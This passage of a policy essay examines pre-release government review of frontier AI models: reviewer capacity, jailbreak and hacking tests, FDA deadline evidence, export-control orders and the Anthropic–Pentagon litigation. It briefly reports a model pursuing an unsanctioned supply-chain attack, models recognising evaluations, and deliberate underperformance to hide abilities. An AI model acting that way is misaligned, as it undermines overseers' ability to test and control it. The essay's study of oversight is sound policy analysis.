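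The pace of actual releases has varied a lot. Developers released six leading models between 9 June and early September 2026, slower than the assumed rate. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September, and Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Those two companies released four models in a month, slightly faster than the rate assumed for all five companies. OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it.

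| Average number under review | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five developers, one release each every six weeks | 1.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Summer pace: six models in three months | 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| September pace: four models in a month | 1.9 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

If the agency treated Sol and Luna as two versions of one product, the September figure for a 30-day review would fall to 3. If it also had to review every significant update, the figure would be higher.

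If reviews took 90 days, a developer that releases a model every six weeks would submit its third model before it got a decision on the first. Its engineers would learn about a weakness in the first model only after they had built the next two, perhaps with the same weakness. A 90-day limit is therefore impractical at this pace, however many people the agency hires.

The agency's workload would also sometimes rise well above the average. If models arrived at random times at the assumed rate, the agency would have six or more 30-day reviews under way about 15% of the time. Real releases are probably more bunched than that, because companies try to answer a rival's launch with one of their own. An agency staffed for the average would fall behind when several companies wanted a decision at once.

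CAISI's record suggests that it would struggle already. It has completed about two evaluations a month, and the five-developer scenario would bring in 3.6.

A longer deadline doesn't solve a shortage of staff. If 30 people did nothing but review models, and 0.83 models arrived each week, they could spend 30 ÷ 0.83 = 36 staff-weeks on each one, whatever the deadline. About 18 people would work on each model at a time with a 14-day deadline, and fewer than three with a 90-day deadline. A longer review would still give testers time to wait for results and try a repaired safeguard.

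In practice, CAISI couldn't spend all 36 staff-weeks on pre-release testing because it also does other work. NIST lists recent evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and guidance for developers on handling incidents during training and testing.

A thorough safeguard test, like the one Fable 5 went through before launch, can take thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours is 50 staff-weeks, more than CAISI could give one model working alone. With IFP's $84 million and a proportional increase in staff, CAISI would have about 200 staff-weeks per model. Private auditors and British testers could add to that. But in September the White House asked AISI to wait its turn, which prevented the two governments from testing at the same time. Done in sequence, two 14-day tests take 28 days instead of 14.

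### What a month of testing can find

A month is enough for a useful test of known risks if the tests already exist. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI dated its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, although it seems to have finished the published version somewhat after that. CAISI could download the model, so it didn't have to negotiate access or wait for a developer to fix anything.

Safeguard tests are taking longer because safeguards are improving. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still got past the protections of every system they had tested. A few hours fits easily in a 30-day review, but if the next generation takes several hundred hours, a small team could run out of time and report that it had found nothing. Readers of such a report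 would need to know how long the team had tried.

Computing power limits tests as much as time does. In July AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI had already run into this limit with Mythos Preview in April. A criminal group or foreign government with more money could get better hacking results from the same model than the testers did.

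IFP's $84 million budget may be too small for fast, competent review. Weinbaum and Tellis set aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $6 million a year. That is about $130,000 for each of the 43 models that would arrive each year in the five-developer scenario, before any is spent on foreign models. The speed at which models mastered AISI's expert-level hacking tasks also suggests that test suites will need major updates sooner than the many years Weinbaum and Tellis expect.

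Interpreting the results also takes skilled people. Testers have to try different tools and instructions to find the best a model can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. AI can help with some of this reading, but someone has to check its work.

Explaining bad behaviour can take months. On 23 October, according to its list of posts, AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. If this was one of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests, the explanation took about three months. Fast reviewers could have found the behaviour before a deadline and held the model back, but they couldn't have said with any confidence how to fix it.

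#### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell them apart. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people managed 92%. Models have become much more capable since then, so testers shouldn't assume that a current one will mistake a test for real use.

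According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing company Apollo Research got early versions of the model in late January, less than two weeks before release. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

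A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters much less for hacking tests, because a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, whatever it believes about its situation. The exception is a model that deliberately does badly to hide an ability. In tests for loss of control, recognition undermines the main evidence. Another two weeks might help testers build more convincing scenarios, but they probably need to do most of that research between reviews. This is a good reason to pay for a permanent staff instead of assembling a team whenever a worrying model appears. The weakness of the evidence is also a reason to let reviewers report "we don't know" as a finding.

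### What deadlines did to drug review

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to finish most reviews by set dates. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied the effect of these deadlines with Zucker and Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before a deadline, and they compared drugs approved in the final two months with drugs approved at other times.

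| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs leave the market, so the true effect could be small or very large.

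FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal and argued that the agency's own records didn't support the link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some errors and stood by their conclusion. In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

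Another possible explanation is that drugs with ambiguous trial results may both take longer to review and be more dangerous, which would produce some of the same pattern even if nobody hurried. The studies are good evidence that approvals made just before a deadline deserve extra scrutiny, but weaker evidence that removing the deadlines would have prevented the harm. They also don't count patients who would have suffered while waiting for a good drug.

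The FDA comparison applies only partly to AI. FDA reviewers usually have six months or more, and they mainly study trials that the company has already finished. AI testers would have 30 days to run many of their own tests, so a one-week delay would matter much more. Also, a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a date, but under OpenAI's and De Mooy's proposals the model could go on sale. An AI reviewer with doubts on day 29 would have to find grounds for a restriction by the next day or let the deadline pass.

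This strengthens the case for one short extension and for giving the developer the main findings halfway through, so that the last days can be used to argue over the findings rather than to discover them. The agency should record how close to the deadline it made each decision and, after release, retest some of the models it approved close to the deadline. With about 40 reviews a year, it could start to see within a few years whether it had the FDA's problem.

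### What waiting costs defenders

A slow review also does harm if it keeps a model from the people who fix software. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about 45 days last spring, or over 220 a day. At that rate, getting Mythos Preview 30 days later would have put them roughly 6,700 discoveries behind. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power grids and hospitals, still had no access to the model weeks after its release, according to IFP.

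Those numbers probably overstate the harm from delay, because patching flaws was slower than finding them. Open-source maintainers already had a long backlog, so finding another thousand flaws a week earlier wouldn't have protected anyone until someone fixed them. A new model that is only slightly better than the one defenders already use also adds less than Mythos Preview did. But if a model could write and check patches as well as find flaws, it would speed up patching, and each week of delay would then do much more harm.

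Most of this harm is avoidable, because defenders don't have to wait for every test that a public release needs. A hospital's security team can start using a model before anyone knows whether criminals could jailbreak the public version. Sexton would give defenders access first, but under the executive order, defenders outside the government may have to wait for the whole review.

Defenders shouldn't get a model on the first day of the review. The July incident suggests that testers should first check whether the model takes dangerous actions on its own when it has access to real networks, and the developer should confirm that each partner can keep it secure. If these checks took ten days of the 30-day review, defenders would still get the model 20 days before the public.

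## Does formal procedure limit political favour?

If defenders get a model before the public does, someone has to choose the defenders. An official who can make that choice, or hold a model back, can use that power to help friends and hurt critics. Supporters of a standing review expect written rules to make this harder, while many sceptics expect rules to give officials a stronger tool. A legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began three months before the June interventions, provides evidence for both views.

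### What the Commerce Department can do by letter

The law behind the June order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this through public regulations. But it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received, if it sees a risk in particular exports, such as the risk that they will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

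This power is useful. If officials learn that machine tools bound for a civilian factory will really go to a missile plant, they can stop the shipment the next day without publishing what they know.

Congress also exempted the bureau's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. So the bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments, and a company can't ask a court to strike down a letter just because its reasoning is poor. The company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials did something the export law plainly forbids, though the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied this narrow test when it refused to suspend the blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that officials had linked to forced labour.

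A company can usually appeal within the government to the under secretary who runs the bureau. Kessler held that post in June, so Anthropic would have been asking him to overrule a letter from his boss.

#### Does using a model online count as an export?

The June order could cover foreigners inside the United States because export law has long recognized "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to the engineer's home country.

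But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay on a server. In older guidance on cloud computing, the bureau treated letting customers run software on a provider's server as a service, not as an export.

The department could reply that some answers, such as a working exploit, are controlled technology. That would justify restricting those answers, but not all access to the model. The department could also point out that the Act covers certain help that Americans give to foreign military intelligence services, even if nothing is exported. That provision fits the risk Lutnick cited, but applying it to every foreign customer and to Anthropic's own foreign employees would be hard to justify.

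The department withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court is known to have settled the question. The uncertainty alone makes the power broader, because few companies would risk criminal penalties to find out whether the department's interpretation was right. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to check both who logs in to a restricted model and who uses any internal tool that automatically sends requests to it.

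### What ordinary administrative law would add

When the APA applies in full, an agency that writes a general rule normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its final decision. An order about a single company requires much less, often just a brief explanation. In either case, a court can set the decision aside as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges generally look at the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided, so officials can't defend the decision with reasons they came up with later.

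If this standard had applied to the Fable 5 order, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence about the jailbreak. If it hadn't compared Fable 5 with older models, it would probably also have had to explain why. The department would have won easily if Fox Business's sources were right about how serious the jailbreak was, but it might well have lost if Anthropic was right.

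However, the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking procedures, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. The Pentagon case gives some idea of how much they defer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

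On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

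Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and signed the formal designation on 3 March.

#### The government's account

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a tool in wartime if the manufacturer decides what the tool may do. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later found ample support for this concern in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it.

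Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, but Thayer argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason not to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the same in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawsuits were about whether the government could go further. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

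#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
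| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because the law is about covert sabotage | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, officials acted before giving notice | Yes, notice came promptly, with a chance to respond |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The different wording explains some of the disagreement. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors", and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing and able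 to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk.

If the majority's reading stands, a developer could find that CAISI praises its model's safeguards while the Pentagon treats some of them as a reason to exclude the model.

The courts also interpreted the same sequence of events in opposite ways. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and punished it only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

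Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its public criticism came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove it would have acted anyway. The majority found that Anthropic hadn't shown its speech was the cause.

The best evidence for Lin's view is the Pentagon's own four-page justification, which says that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon would have had little reason to mention this if public criticism had played no part.

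#### What the required procedures achieved

Section 3252 contains the kind of safeguards that supporters of a standing review want. Before designating a company, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones officials considered. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

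So the required procedures didn't stop officials from acting, but they made it much easier for a judge to see what had gone wrong. Lin could compare what officials had done with what the law required, while a judge reviewing the June export letter would have had almost nothing to compare it with.

Court review was also slow. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. If Anthropic had challenged the June order the day it arrived and got a ruling just as quickly, the ruling would have come only one day before the department lifted the order on day 18. Lin's final ruling took almost six months. In the meantime, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic about the designation, many worried about being associated with the company.

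The appeals court gave no temporary relief. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s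 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

#### Is this evidence about the June order?

The dispute makes it more plausible that officials treated Anthropic worse than its competitors in June. The president and the defence secretary had publicly attacked the company less than four months earlier, and Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request.

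But the difference has other explanations. Fable 5 was already on sale and had a reported jailbreak, whereas OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which it hadn't launched yet. A different department issued the June order. Relations had also improved since February. In April, Amodei had talks with White House officials about Mythos that Anthropic called "productive and constructive", and news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using the model.

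The best test would be how the Commerce Department handled another company's model with similar abilities and an equally serious jailbreak after release. No such case is public, and the department hasn't published a standard that shows how it would have handled one.

### When pressure breaches the First Amendment

A company can challenge an order but may have nothing to challenge when officials make an informal request. The Constitution still provides some protection against informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop working with it. According to the complaint, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group had stated a valid First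 Amendment claim. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not coerce a company in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. OpenAI could make a decent argument that the GPT-5.6 request was coercive, because the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market.

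OpenAI would still probably lose under *Vullo*, because officials appear to have been worried about hacking, not about anyone's opinions. Its case would be much stronger if they had delayed the model because the model or Altman had criticised the president. *Vullo* therefore protects companies from ideological pressure but does little about a safety request that is merely unreasonable. A remedy may also be slow. The NRA sued in 2018 and won at the Supreme Court six years later, but in 2025 an appeals court held that Maria Vullo, the official it had sued, was immune from damages.

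#### Would a release ban be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before publication. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, for instance, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, the way programmers read source code. The government could also argue that it is restricting what a product does, such as breaking into computers, rather than what it expresses. A developer that publishes its weights for others to study probably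 has a stronger First Amendment claim than one that sells access to a hosted model.

If courts decided that releasing a model is speech, some kinds of review might still survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set limits for states that required a censor to approve films before they were shown. Within a short, fixed time, the censor had to either approve the film or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. The court then had to rule promptly.

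Some proposals for AI contain similar limits. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, and under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to ask a court for any restriction. A review with both features would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than an open-ended hold.

### Early access as a favour

Officials can also reward companies by helping to choose which trusted partners get early access to a model. A security firm that gets a powerful model 30 days before its competitors can find and fix flaws they don't know about, then use that record to win their customers. Companies that want to stay on the list therefore have a reason not to criticise those officials.

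The government generally may not withhold a benefit to punish someone for their speech, even if nobody has a right to the benefit. The Supreme Court applied this principle to government contractors in 1996. But a company that was never invited to become a trusted partner usually can't tell whether officials disliked its politics, doubted its security or hadn't heard of it.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed published criteria, which would help limit political favour because a rejected utility could point to a specific criterion that it meets. NIST would write the criteria after consulting the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

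Published criteria still leave room for favouritism in judging whether an applicant can keep the model secure, and in choosing among qualified applicants if there are too few places. Officials could reduce the risk by giving every rejected applicant a written reason and by publishing the order of priority beforehand. They could also name the partners once the model is on general release, when secrecy would serve little purpose.

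#### Separating the assessor from the standard-setter

The Federation would have the Defense Department designate the research centres that act as outside assessors. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable.

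A separate assessor would make it harder for NSA staff to quietly move the threshold for one company. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so Hegseth's department would oversee the agency that sets the standard, and choose and pay the people who check it, while it was in court against one of the leading developers. It would be better for a civilian agency to choose the assessors. NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity research centre, which MITRE also runs.

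Anthropic's history suggests a more basic problem, which is that a good assessment protects a developer only if officials can't ignore it and use a different legal power. Before the dispute, the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP authorisation at the highest level for unclassified work. Neither approval prevented the designation nine months later.

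### Which safeguards address which abuses

The Pentagon dispute makes the Cato Institute's worry about a politicised agency more credible, because Hegseth's staff produced the required documents after he had announced the result. A permanent agency could also decide against a model first and produce the documents afterwards, and it would have more staff and clearer authority to keep the model off the market.

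But the Cato Institute also notes that an administration needs only one legal tool, such as an export control or a supply chain designation, to retaliate against an AI company. Officials already have both, so creating an agency with limited powers wouldn't introduce political favouritism. The worst outcome would be a law that created the agency but left the older powers unchanged, because officials could then use whichever power had the fewest limits.

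| Abuse | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials decide first and find reasons later | Written reasons and a complete record before an order takes effect | Emergencies need an exception, which officials may overuse |
| They treat a critic more harshly | The same standard for equally capable models, with published results | There may be no comparable model |
| The person negotiating with a company also assesses its risks | Separate assessor and decision-maker | Both may work for the same department |
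| Friends get early access | Published criteria and written reasons for each refusal | Judging an applicant's security takes discretion |
| Officials apply pressure in private | A public log of requests to delay or limit a model | Companies may be afraid to report an unlogged request |
| Officials switch to a law with fewer limits | One exclusive procedure for safety restrictions | They may describe the risk as something else |
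| Developers influence their reviewers | Assessors whom developers don't choose or pay, and published dissents | Few people outside the industry have the skills |

Conflicts of interest are already a concern. Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic, is now in charge of building the system AI companies will use to report jailbreaks and breaches to the government. Anthropic will have to give sensitive information about its weaknesses to an official who called the company "hostile" in March. Congress or the White House could address this by sending the reports to a different office.

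Many of these safeguards depend on judges to enforce them, and the September ruling suggests that some judges will accept a plausible national security reason. Automatic limits are more reliable because the company doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. One such limit is for an order to lapse after 14 days unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. Another is a duty to publish each restriction on the day it starts, which would have let Congress and the press question the June order without waiting for someone to leak the letter.
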